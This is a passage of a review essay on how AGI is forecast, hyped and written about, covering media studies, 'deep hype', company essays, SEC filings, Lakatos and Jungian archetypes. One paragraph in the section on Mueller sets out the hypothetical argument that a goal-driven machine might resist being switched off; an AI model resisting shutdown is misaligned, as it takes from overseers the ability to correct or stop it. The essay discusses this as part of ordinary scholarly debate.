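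Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the split as a sign of disagreement about what AGI means and how mature it is. The split could also come from different beliefs about what current models can do. A better survey would describe a machine's successes and failures in detail and then ask whether it is AGI. Respondents would all have the same facts, so any remaining disagreement would be about what the term means.

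People may not notice such differences. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much", even though the forecasts varied enormously.

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still agree about the near future. Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so their results for that one year give little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI.

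A forecast can also be badly wrong when the event it predicts is clearly defined. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI proposed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. If the proof holds up, the forecast was far too cautious, even though it was clear what would count as a proof.

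Agreement among forecasters would not show that AGI is possible, either. In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier calculated when Vulcan, a supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, might cross the face of the Sun. Astronomers knew what to look for and watched for it in March 1877, but the planet did not exist.

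## Studies of how researchers, companies and the press write about AGI

Most people learn what to expect from AGI through articles, interviews and company announcements. Scholars of media and technology study these texts to find out how the idea of a thinking machine spreads and why it lasts. They mostly use "myth" in Mosco's sense, to mean a story that continues to matter to people, whether or not it is true.

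### Two magazines from 1950 to 1975

The most systematic of these studies, *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020), examines how Scientific American and New Scientist covered AI between 1950 and 1975, before the term AGI existed. The great hope of those years was a machine with general, human-like intelligence, close to what people now call AGI.

One study took 1,240 articles from Scientific American's index and about 600 more from New Scientist, found by going through every issue from its launch in 1956. The researchers then chose about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine, read them closely and identified three recurring themes.

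Writers borrowed words from other fields, especially words for people and animals, to describe machines. In 1971 New Scientist published a report called "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". The robot used a simulated sense of touch to gather information about objects, but the headline suggested that it had emotions.

Writers also presented shortcomings as future achievements. In a 1972 New Scientist article about chess programs, Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, admitted that no single technique would bring about a "magic transformation", but added that the consequences of good methods for representing chess knowledge "could be great".

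The third pattern is controversy. Natale and Ballatore found doubters in the magazines from the beginning, although historians often describe early AI as a rise followed by disillusionment around 1970, after its promises failed. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes helped the story of the thinking machine by bringing it attention and space.

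Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist, gave his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense* the subtitle *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, using "myth" as an insult. On Natale and Ballatore's account, attacks like this also keep people debating the question, because they give believers something to answer and newcomers something to read. But Natale and Ballatore cite Taube only in passing, as a critic who found the field's assumptions naive, and don't trace his book's influence. A historian would need the reviews and replies that followed to show that the book helped the idea Taube was attacking.

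### Whether controversy keeps a story alive

Ballatore and Natale developed the third pattern in a later chapter, *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023). They argue that failures also sustain the myth, because the myth depends on a question nobody can settle. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal powers, where believers and sceptics have argued for decades and the argument holds the field together. They add that AI has far better results to show. Their recent example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers declared sentient. Google rejected the claim, and the dispute put thinking machines back in the news.

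The press still reports claims of AGI alongside disagreement about what the term means. When Jensen Huang first declared that AGI had been achieved, in March 2026, Fortune ran the story as *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) and followed the claim with "But no one can agree on what that means".

Almost anything seems to confirm the theory. If praise, criticism and failure all keep the myth alive, it is hard to say what would end it. Controversy alone is clearly not enough to sustain a myth. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The claim caused a furious argument, but most physicists had lost interest within a couple of years. Criticism can also do real damage. Ballatore and Natale accept that major funders cut their spending on AI from 1974, and that many researchers then avoided the term for a decade.

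The magazines show that the story survived while it was controversial. To test whether the controversy helped it survive, someone would have to compare ideas that attracted a lot of criticism with similar ideas that attracted little, and see which lasted longer.

### Who built the story

C. Dianne Martin had argued earlier, from opinion polls and newspaper articles, that journalists created the image of the computer as an "awesome thinking machine", while computer scientists tried to correct it. Natale and Ballatore disagree, because researchers wrote some of the boldest articles in the two magazines they studied. The mathematician John Kemeny told readers of Scientific American in 1955 that "a normal human being is like the universal machine" and could learn to do anything, given enough time. He saw no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines. Some seventy years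 later, Demis Hassabis made much the same comparison in his defence of general intelligence.

A few articles like Kemeny's are enough to show that journalists weren't the only people who built the myth. But Natale and Ballatore chose these magazines partly because researchers wrote for them, so the articles don't show how much each group contributed. The two also considered Communications of the ACM, a journal for computing professionals, but left it out because too little of it was relevant. That could mean that computer scientists talked about thinking machines less among themselves than in public, which would support Martin's argument. Natale and Ballatore also don't report how many of the roughly 200 articles contain each pattern, so readers can't tell whether the patterns dominate the magazines or only recur in them.

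### The rule of symmetry

Natale and Ballatore follow the principle of symmetry, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976. It holds that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. For example, a historian who explains belief in perpetual-motion machines by wishful thinking, ambitious inventors and credulous investors must look for the same kinds of cause behind belief in aeroplanes in 1900. She can't explain that belief just by saying that aeroplanes work, since nobody had yet seen one fly.

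The rule is sensible for studying how beliefs spread, but it limits what such a study can conclude. In 1964 the engineer William Glanville predicted in New Scientist that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. By 1984 many cities did run their traffic signals from a central computer. In 1960 an unsigned article in the same magazine suggested that AI might help to find a cure for cancer, because cancer could be seen as an error in a feedback system, but no such cure has arrived. Both articles fit the second pattern, so we can't judge whether a prediction is good by whether the text fits that pattern.

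For the same reason, these studies can't show that AGI is impossible or that it is coming. Ballatore and Natale call themselves "epistemologically agnostic" about human-level AI, but conclude that hopes of reaching it are "still likely to be disappointed". They may be right, but an analysis of magazine articles can't support a forecast about engineering.

### "Deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies similar ideas to AGI. He argues that ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints, while "deep hype" is about a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment continue. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money.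 The other five concern its effects on regulation, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

His most useful claim is that a technology with a vague purpose is easier to defend when it disappoints than one with a precise purpose. His example of a precise purpose is insulin. If it had failed to control diabetes, nobody could have defended it by saying it was for something else. But a developer whose AGI disappoints can change the definition, the application or the date.

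The dates Belsunces Gonçalves quotes give this argument mixed support. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then ends in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong. But Belsunces Gonçalves also quotes Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis, who said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Those years are close, so if these predictions prove hard to check, it will be because AGI lacks a definition, not because the dates are remote.

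Belsunces Gonçalves bases his argument on "a series of statements and documents" from leading figures in AGI. He gives no rule for choosing them, and he acknowledges that ChatGPT helped him find some of his material. Readers therefore can't tell whether he passed over leaders who made modest or precise claims. He fairly calls the paper theoretical. Its claim about vagueness could be tested by comparing how long vaguely defined technologies and precisely defined ones keep their funding after a failure.

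He also abandons symmetry. He first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial, then states that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The sources he cites for the controversy include Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument shows at most that AGI would be very difficult. If somebody built AGI, this part of his theory would be wrong, though he could still be right about how vague promises attracted money.

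### Two essays by company leaders

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads much less text much more closely. He compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) with *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both essays date from the autumn of 2024, and he finds four rhetorical moves in both.

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
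| Disown the role of prophet, then prophesy | Grants that the story won't be entirely positive, then returns to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees human lifespans doubling |
| Make the future look inevitable | Puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI would speed humanity towards the democracy it was already heading for |
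| Admit a problem without giving up the forecast | Says jobs will change, but people won't run out of things to do | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
| Make the company seem necessary without advertising it | Says "we" for both humanity and the developers | Mentions Anthropic only twice |

Altman and Amodei run rival companies, write very differently and have good reason to sound different. Barkett therefore thinks the structure their writing shares comes at least partly from their companies' position. Each company is building a technology it describes as world-changing, with little regulation and a great deal of money at stake, and needs the public to accept that it should be the one to build it.

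The quotations are well chosen, but the four moves are less distinct than they appear in the table. Barkett's example of Altman disowning prophecy is a sentence in which Altman concedes that there will be risks, and it would fit equally well in the third row. Amodei's five limits also seem to affect his forecast more than Barkett allows, since Amodei uses them to explain why he expects biology to go about ten times faster and not a hundred times.

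The larger problem is that both essays come from heads of AI companies, so the study has no case in which the supposed cause is absent. Barkett admits this, and also that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. He mentions two earlier visions of a technological future, the American "Atoms for Peace" programme and South Korea's plans for nuclear power, but he doesn't analyse their texts. He only points out that they came from governments, which answer to voters. An optimistic essay about AI by a university scientist with no company to promote would be a better check. If it made the same four moves, they would probably be features of the genre rather than results of the companies' position.

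Barkett says he studied how the essays work, not how readers received them, so his paper is not evidence that either essay persuaded anyone.

### Tests as public spectacle

Hong (2024) argues in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* that public trials of AI systems work as dramas that teach audiences what a breakthrough looks like. His examples include an AI-generated picture that won an art prize at a local fair, the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and a United Nations event where humanoid robots gave a press conference.

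Hong thinks the audience makes the same mistake each time by treating a convincing output as proof of a human-like process. He compares this to how people reacted to a mechanical duck that the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in eighteenth-century France. The duck appeared to eat and then defecate. The droppings were almost certainly inside it beforehand, but well into the next century people assumed that it contained some kind of artificial intestine.

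Hong extends the criticism to Turing. Turing's theory doesn't require an average interrogator or a five-minute limit, and Hong thinks Turing chose these conditions because they made an effective demonstration. He thinks replacing the imitation game with a better test wouldn't help, because the new test would still be a contest between people and machines for a title.

Hong's best example is GPT-4's bar exam result. OpenAI announced that the model had scored in the 90th percentile, and the press repeated the claim. An independent evaluation later found that OpenAI hadn't specified how it estimated the percentile, which seemed to rest on an unrepresentative set of human scores. This supports Hong's point that an announcement has its effect before anyone checks it. But the correction came from more careful measurement, so testing can weaken a story as well as strengthen it. Results on ARC-AGI-3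 did both in 2026, as the best score rose from near zero to near the maximum.

Hong's paper is an essay that uses examples rather than a survey of AI tests, so it doesn't show how many tests are spectacles. Most of the benchmarks that engineers run every week are not publicity events. Hong also treats it as established that current systems have no direct route to general intelligence. Like Belsunces Gonçalves's claim about feasibility, this needs evidence from outside the study of texts.

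### Counting the words

Counts from large-scale studies can reduce the problem of hand-picked examples, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that such studies of how people discuss AI are still fairly few. In one of them, Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for its use in healthcare.

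*Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (Caporal, 2026) reports that 29 companies used AGI-related language in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January 2023 and 14 October 2026, and that 21 of them started after June 2025. The count comes from The Motley Fool, which publishes investment advice and benefits when investors have new worries.

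The Motley Fool searched for five terms, including "AGI" and "superintelligence", and counted them only when a company was discussing its own business, such as its risks, strategy or spending. This is stricter than Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*, which counts a single AI-related term in an annual report as disclosure, but someone has to judge each case. The search also combines different ideas. Meta's annual report, for example, discusses superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence.

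The rise is real but small. Among 515 large American companies, 437 (85%) mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026, but only Meta used any of the five AGI terms in those reports. Of the 29 companies that used the terms, 20 did so only in press releases or documents for selling shares. Some were repeating a partner's words. Amazon and AMD, for example, each filed a press release containing OpenAI's standard description of its mission. Fourteen companies presented AGI as part of their strategy or as an opportunity, and six presented it as a risk.

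Huang announced on X that AGI had arrived, but none of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 mentions it. A company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in those reports, so Nvidia's lawyers may not have wanted to defend the claim. Nvidia may also have left AGI out only because it had no effect on the quarter's results. A study of speeches and essays alone would have missed this difference between the company's public statements and its financial reports.

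### What fusion and genomics would add

Belsunces Gonçalves likens AGI to nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, and Barkett mentions genomics in passing, but neither examines how people wrote about these technologies. Without comparing that writing with writing about AGI, we can't tell which features are unique to AGI.

Genomics would be a good comparison because it had a precise target and also inspired grand claims. The Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA and announced in 2003 that it had essentially finished. Three years earlier, President Clinton had said that the work would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases, which has happened much more slowly. If articles about genomics from the 1990s contain the same borrowed metaphors and appeals to the future as articles about AGI, those features can't be signs of an empty project.

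Fusion power has been forecast to be a few decades away for most of its history, as AGI often has. But physicists agree on the goal, and the Sun shows that fusion is possible. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. Newspapers could report both figures, so readers could see how far away a power station still was. If writers about fusion postpone their dates as freely as writers about AGI, the vague definition of AGI can't be the main reason its dates are postponed.

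For a larger comparison, researchers could collect articles about fifty technologies that people promised between 1950 and 1980, remove the names, and ask readers who don't know the outcomes to mark each pattern. They could then check whether any pattern was more common among the technologies that failed. This would follow Bloor's rule, because the readers would treat every technology alike, and it might produce weak evidence about AGI's prospects. The researchers would have to choose the technologies from magazines of the time, because people today remember the successes and the famous failures much better than the promises that were quietly dropped.

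## The argument that AGI works as a myth or an archetype

Researchers can study articles and speeches to learn how the story of AGI spreads, but not whether a machine could ever match it. Some critics try to settle that question by arguing that AGI is a mistaken belief, a story companies tell to raise money, or a very old fantasy about artificial people.

### AGI as a mistaken belief

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Milton Mueller blames fears of an AGI catastrophe on three connected fallacies. The first is unlimited generality, the idea that a single machine could handle every kind of problem. The second is anthropomorphism, or attributing human goals, desires and a will to survive to machines. The third is the assumption that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, worries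 that these ideas distract governments from the real problems of digital technology.

His argument is roughly this:

1. People fear AGI because they expect a machine with unlimited generality, human motives and unlimited power.
2. There is no good reason to expect such a machine.
3. So the fear of AGI comes from a false belief.

The conclusion follows for one particular picture of AGI, but most published definitions describe something different. Hendrycks and colleagues require ten abilities at the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter requires the ability to do most economically valuable work, and Chollet focuses on the skills that people can acquire. None of these goes far beyond the human range. Legg and Hutter come closest to unlimited generality, because their equation covers every environment a computer could simulate, but any agent can have a score on it, even a very low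 one. Only AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score, is general without limit, and nobody can build it because it would need infinite computing power.

The definitions mostly avoid anthropomorphism too. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their list of abilities from human psychology, which may be a poor guide to machines, but they don't require a machine to want anything. Legg and Hutter's agent receives its rewards from its environment. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could describe a machine that works without supervision or one that has aims of its own. A machine would need only the first kind of autonomy to replace an accountant.

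No definition in this group mentions power. A machine could get a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test while running on a computer with no connection to the outside world, where its intelligence would not by itself give it power.

People who expect a catastrophe also have a reply to the charge of anthropomorphism. A chess program protects its queen without wanting anything, because losing the queen makes it harder to win. A machine with some other goal might resist being switched off, because that would make its goal harder to reach. This prediction may be wrong about real machines, but it doesn't depend on their having human desires.

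Even if all the fears are baseless, AGI could still arrive. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They were wrong, but the collider was real. Somebody could accept all of Mueller's criticisms and still expect a machine that does most office work by 2030. His argument works best against the belief in a godlike machine. If he is right, that belief is a myth in the everyday sense.

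### A story that serves its tellers

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) make a different argument under the same title. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say the term helps wealthy companies avoid accountability. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to conspiracy thinking, because believers feel they have seen a truth others miss and the idea is flexible enough to survive any number of failed predictions about when AGI will arrive.

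Together, these two articles support the following argument:

1. "AGI" has no precise meaning, and each definition suits whoever proposes it.
2. Promoters can change the definition or the date, so no disappointment counts against them.
3. The promise brings them investment, public money and lighter regulation.
4. So AGI is a story that serves their interests and not a technology that anyone is about to build.

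There is good evidence that powerful people use the term "AGI" loosely. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it, and that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office. They open with a remark by Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but wasn't the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow.

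The claim that every definition suits its author is harder to support. The reported $100 billion profit figure, which Hanna and Bender describe as much better defined than the others, protected Microsoft against OpenAI, so the two companies had opposite interests in it. Hendrycks and colleagues put OpenAI's leading model well short of AGI, which did little to help the industry.

The story of AGI has plausibly influenced public policy, but its influence has had limits. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had just passed. The Senate removed that ban a few weeks later by 99 votes to 1. Several of their other examples are about AI in general. California's governor proposed using "AI" against traffic jams and homelessness, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that "AI" would crash wages and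 make goods almost free. If "AI" attracts the same promises, the vagueness of "AGI" can't be the main thing that makes them possible.

Heaven's comparison to conspiracy theories fits some believers in AGI better than others. Conspiracy theories usually accuse a secret group of a hidden plan, but AI companies announce their plans publicly. Committed conspiracy theorists also tend to treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, while many people who expect AGI change their minds in response to events. In 2025 forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, which they would have had no reason to do if their belief were unfalsifiable.

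### Whether AGI is a degenerating research programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described more exactly how supporters can protect a theory from contrary evidence. He thought we should judge a whole research programme over time instead of a single theory. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest failure.

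Astronomy has examples of both a successful and a failed adjustment. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to where he had predicted. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

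An independent researcher, Longmire, applied Lakatos's idea to AGI in early 2026. The argument treats changes in the definition as adjustments to the protective belt:

| Period | What went wrong, according to Longmire | How the definition changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | | AGI means human-level ability in general, with the Turing test as the benchmark |
| 2020–2023 | Language models pass informal Turing tests but can't reason or plan | Google DeepMind proposes levels of capability |
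| 2024 | Models reach top scores on benchmarks but many business projects fail | Researchers write harder benchmarks; OpenAI adopts an economic definition |
| 2025–2026 | | Chen and colleagues say that AGI is already here, without requiring understanding or autonomy |

Longmire counts the change to levels of capability as progressive because it predicted that scores would keep rising. The later changes predicted nothing new and, in Longmire's view, lowered the requirements until existing machines could meet them.

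The source is weak. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, and Longmire had openly used AI to draft it and survey the literature. Neither fact refutes the argument, but Longmire gets at least one important date wrong. OpenAI's economic definition was already in its 2018 charter, before Microsoft invested, so the company can't have invented it in 2024 to explain away disappointing results. Legg and Hutter also left understanding out of their definition in 2007, long before there were language models whose shortcomings it could excuse.

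The changes don't all lower the requirements either. When models did well on Chollet's first puzzles, his foundation wrote harder ones. The definitions in the table also come from different people. If one astronomer says that a planet must orbit the Sun and another says that it needn't, neither has rescued a failed prediction. To show degeneration in Lakatos's sense, we would have to find the same people changing a definition to save a claim they had already made.

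A definition such as "AGI means the abilities of a well-educated adult" sets what would count as AGI and isn't really a claim about the world. "Larger language models will lead to AGI" is such a claim, and it could be the core of a research programme because events can count against it. If supporters of larger models switched to an easier definition just after their models failed to meet the original one, their programme would be degenerating, but the original definition would still be as testable as before.

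Some of the evidence for degeneration is also already out of date. Longmire cited a fall in scores from 85% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark to about 1% on the second as a sign that machines can't handle unfamiliar tasks. But GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the third, even with the less favourable harness. Longmire had given a 20% to 25% chance that AI agents would produce a genuine surprise within two years, and said that stable, long-running work on new tasks would make the programme progressive again. The games Astra played are shorter and simpler than such work, but its results at least weaken the claim that the programme had stalled.

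The failure of business projects is poor evidence about AGI. The surveys used as evidence found failure rates of 70% to 95%, but Longmire himself attributes many of the failures to managers misunderstanding what the system was for. A company can fail for the same reason with an excellent human consultant.

Lakatos also held that degenerating programmes can recover, as Longmire acknowledges. So even a convincing case that AGI research is degenerating would be a reason to invest elsewhere for now, but it would not prove that AGI is an empty idea.

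### Thresholds that people fixed in advance

If nothing could ever count against AGI, nobody could have been wrong about it. But several people made predictions clear enough to fail:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950: by about 2000, an average interrogator will have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes | Missed in 2000; GPT-4.5 managed it about 25 years late |
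| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Missed in 1967; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965: within twenty years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Missed in 1985 |

Simon's 1965 prediction is close to a modern definition of AGI with a date attached, and it was plainly false by 1985. People kept hoping for such machines without a set date, but they didn't deny that the original prediction had failed.

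The results that arrived later than expected are more awkward for both sides. Many people once thought that playing chess at the level of a world champion would require a real mind, but when a computer beat the champion, few concluded that it was generally intelligent. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, he said that he no longer thought chess required such deep thinking.

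An example in Bender's earlier work is also out of date. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people, without ever seeing the things they write about. When one of them, who has only some sticks, asks how to fend off an angry bear, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Ordinary chatbots now answer questions like that sensibly. Bender can still defend her main claim, that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, but she needs a different example to support it.

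Longmire warns that sceptics can make their position impossible to refute if they dismiss each new ability as not real intelligence and never say what would count. The warning is fair, but sceptics sometimes have good reason to change the threshold. Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions, which showed that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence. Hofstadter therefore had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, as did researchers who dropped the Turing test because judges fell for a persona.

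We can separate learning from evasion by asking whether the reason for the change concerns how the machine succeeded, and whether the critic then commits to a new threshold. Gary Marcus committed to one when he agreed on ten tasks with Miles Brundage. Longmire also lists conditions, including that a system passes tests of unfamiliar tasks, corrects its picture of the world from new observations, and gives more varied answers as the tasks become stranger. Astra's results bear on the first two conditions but not on the variety of its answers. Longmire's wording also requires that the system only transform learned patterns. If Astra met every condition and Longmire then decided it must be some other type of system, that would be evasion.

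### Jung's archetypes and the artificial servant

The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Gustav Jung thought that people everywhere inherit certain patterns of imagination, which he called archetypes in a lecture in 1919. Near the end of his life, he described an archetype as "a tendency to form such representations of a motif", rather than a particular picture or story. Rebirth is one of his examples. Legends of the dead rising, of souls entering new bodies and of people who drink a potion and live forever would all come from the same inherited tendency.

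*Psychosociotechnical Imaginaries* (Lukacs, 2026), published in the International Journal of Jungian Studies, applies this tradition to AI. It examines how people experience AI as the psychological Other, meaning something they regard as alien and define themselves against. In a process Lukacs calls "synthetic Othering", people project their inner conflicts onto a machine. She connects this with creation myths, where she finds a recurring tension between human ambition and dread.

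In *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?*, Oancea (2025) argues that science fiction draws on an "archetypal theme" of creations that rebel against their creators, beginning with Lucifer. In *Golem & AI*, Sovhyra, Vytkalov and colleagues (2026) treat the golem, the clay man of Jewish legend, as a symbol of technological progress that raises questions about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake humans.

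Someone who wanted to dismiss AGI on these grounds could argue as follows:

1. People in many times and places have told stories about artificial beings that come to life.
2. The best explanation is an inherited pattern in the human mind.
3. Hopes and fears about AGI fit the same pattern.
4. So AGI tells us about our minds and not about any possible machine.

Lukacs doesn't draw that conclusion. She wants people to see AI as "both an extension and a mirror of the human psyche" and to deal with it more thoughtfully. Her view is compatible with somebody building AGI next year, because people can project their fears onto real things. A man may project his fear of his father onto a boss who may or may not be hostile.

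The stories also have less in common than a quick comparison suggests:

| Story | What brings the being to life | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rava's man, in the Talmud | A rabbi's powers | It can't speak, so another rabbi sends it back to dust |
| The golem, in later versions | Hebrew writing | It serves a rabbi or protects Jews, then runs amok |
| Yen Shih's automaton, in a Taoist book | Craftsmanship in leather, wood and glue | It flirts with the king's ladies; the king is furious, then delighted |
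| Talos, a bronze giant in Greek myth | The god Hephaestus makes him | He guards Crete until the sorceress Medea destroys him |
| Prometheus, in later Greek and Roman versions | He shapes the first people from clay | Zeus punishes him for giving them fire |
| Pygmalion's statue, in Ovid | The goddess Venus | The sculptor marries her |
| The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* | A secret formula | They revolt |

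Of these seven stories, only the later golem tales and *R.U.R.* have creatures that turn on their makers. Talos never rebels, and Prometheus is punished by a god, not by the people he made. Čapek spent most of his adult life in Prague, the city most closely associated with the golem. The set is small and hand-picked, and *Frankenstein* would be another story of rebellion. But Mary Shelley took her theme from books. She subtitled the novel *The Modern Prometheus*, and her creature learns about Adam and Satan by reading *Paradise Lost*.

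*Archaic man meets a marvellous automaton* (Jones, 2017) shows that similar images can have opposite meanings. The Taoist story celebrates a craftsman, and one historian reads it as a lesson that neither people nor the universe needs a conscious controller. In the golem legends, only God can give a soul, so a person who makes an artificial man is competing with God. If both stories came from a single inherited pattern, that pattern would have very little content.

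### Inheritance, retelling or similar lives

Stories might resemble each other for at least three reasons. People might inherit the pattern, hear the stories from one another, or invent similar stories because they live similar lives. Every society has children who disobey their parents and tools that injure their users, so storytellers could easily invent the disobedient tool independently.

Jung offered a test that could help distinguish inherited images from retold ones. As Jones quotes him, an archetypal image must appear in the historical record "in identical form and with the same meaning". The clearest cases would be images that nobody could have learned from a tradition. Jones concludes that the robot of science fiction fails the strict version of this test, because writers consciously developed it from known legends and books that differ in form and meaning. But Jung also allowed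 for every degree of mixture between inherited images and tradition, so hardly any story could count against his theory.

The golem legend has a well-documented history. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) traces it from a single word in the Psalms, meaning unformed matter, through the Talmud and medieval writings. Only by the end of the nineteenth century, about three hundred years after Rabbi Loew of Prague lived, did the legend usually name him as the golem's creator. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, later called a learning machine "the modern counterpart" of the rabbi's golem. In 1965 Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, proposed naming one of Israel's first computers "Golem Aleph". Wiener and Scholem knew the legend and applied it on purpose, so we don't need an inherited pattern to explain why the golem appears in writing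 about computers.

The Taoist automaton looks like a better candidate for independent invention, because ancient China was far from Greece and Judea. Jones dates the book that contains it to about 350 BC. However, some scholars think the surviving text dates from centuries later and the story came from a Buddhist tale, which a monk translated into Chinese in the third century AD. If they are right, even this story may have reached China by retelling.

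A story can also be very old without being rooted in our biology. In 2016 Sara Graça da Silva and Jamshid Tehrani compared fairy tales across the Indo-European languages and concluded that one of them, about a smith who tricks the devil, may date from the Bronze Age.

Good evidence for inheritance would be the same detailed story among groups with no contact for thousands of years, including groups with no machines that could have suggested it. If the story spread by retelling, we should find translations, trade routes and shared accidental details, such as the same unusual name. If people came up with similar stories because they lived similar lives, stories about automata should become common after people start making mechanisms. Jones thinks such legends are unlikely to be older than machines, but notes that a defender of archetypes could point to prehistoric human figurines as an earlier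 form of the same pattern. Nobody knows what those figurines meant to the people who carved them, so we can't check whether they fit the pattern.

### Psychologists' doubts about archetypes

Psychologists have criticised archetypes for much the same fault that critics find in AGI. *Seeking Reason and Rebirth*, an essay in *Culture & Psychology*, describes Jung's reasoning as circular. He inferred archetypes from similarities between images in dreams and myths, then used archetypes to explain those similarities. But the images look similar only when someone ignores their differences, and that person uses the theory to decide which differences to ignore.

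Jung's argument for inheritance was also weak. He thought it would be as absurd for each child to develop the archetypes afresh as for a new sun to rise every morning. But children develop many ideas afresh. Almost every child learns that dropped objects fall, without needing to inherit the idea. Jung also wrote that "endless repetition" had engraved typical situations on the mind. This resembles the discredited theory that children inherit what their parents learned.

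Jung's followers have since defined archetypes as centres in the nervous system, as patterns that emerge from early childhood, and as cosmic principles that unite mind and matter. *Seeking Reason and Rebirth* points out that these definitions conflict and that his own writings support each of them. Christian Roesler, a Jungian, wrote in 2012 that Jungians must stop claiming that archetypes are genetic if they want people to take them seriously. Three psychologists who reviewed an attempt to modernise the theory in 2019 called it "fundamentally broken".

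The essay is more sympathetic, treating the debate as a healthy sign and suggesting that we judge archetypes by whether they help us interpret experience. That is a reasonable use for the idea, but an aid to interpretation can't show that a machine is impossible. The essay also cites a suggestion that doesn't require archetypes to be inherited, in which stories drift towards themes that suit human minds, whatever the reason. The common theme would then be the result of many separate stories rather than their source.

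AGI is currently a more testable concept than the Jungian archetype. Researchers have published tasks and thresholds for AGI, and machines have failed them, but no comparable result would make a committed Jungian give up an archetype. It would therefore be odd to dismiss AGI as too vague to test by calling it an archetype, which is a vaguer concept.

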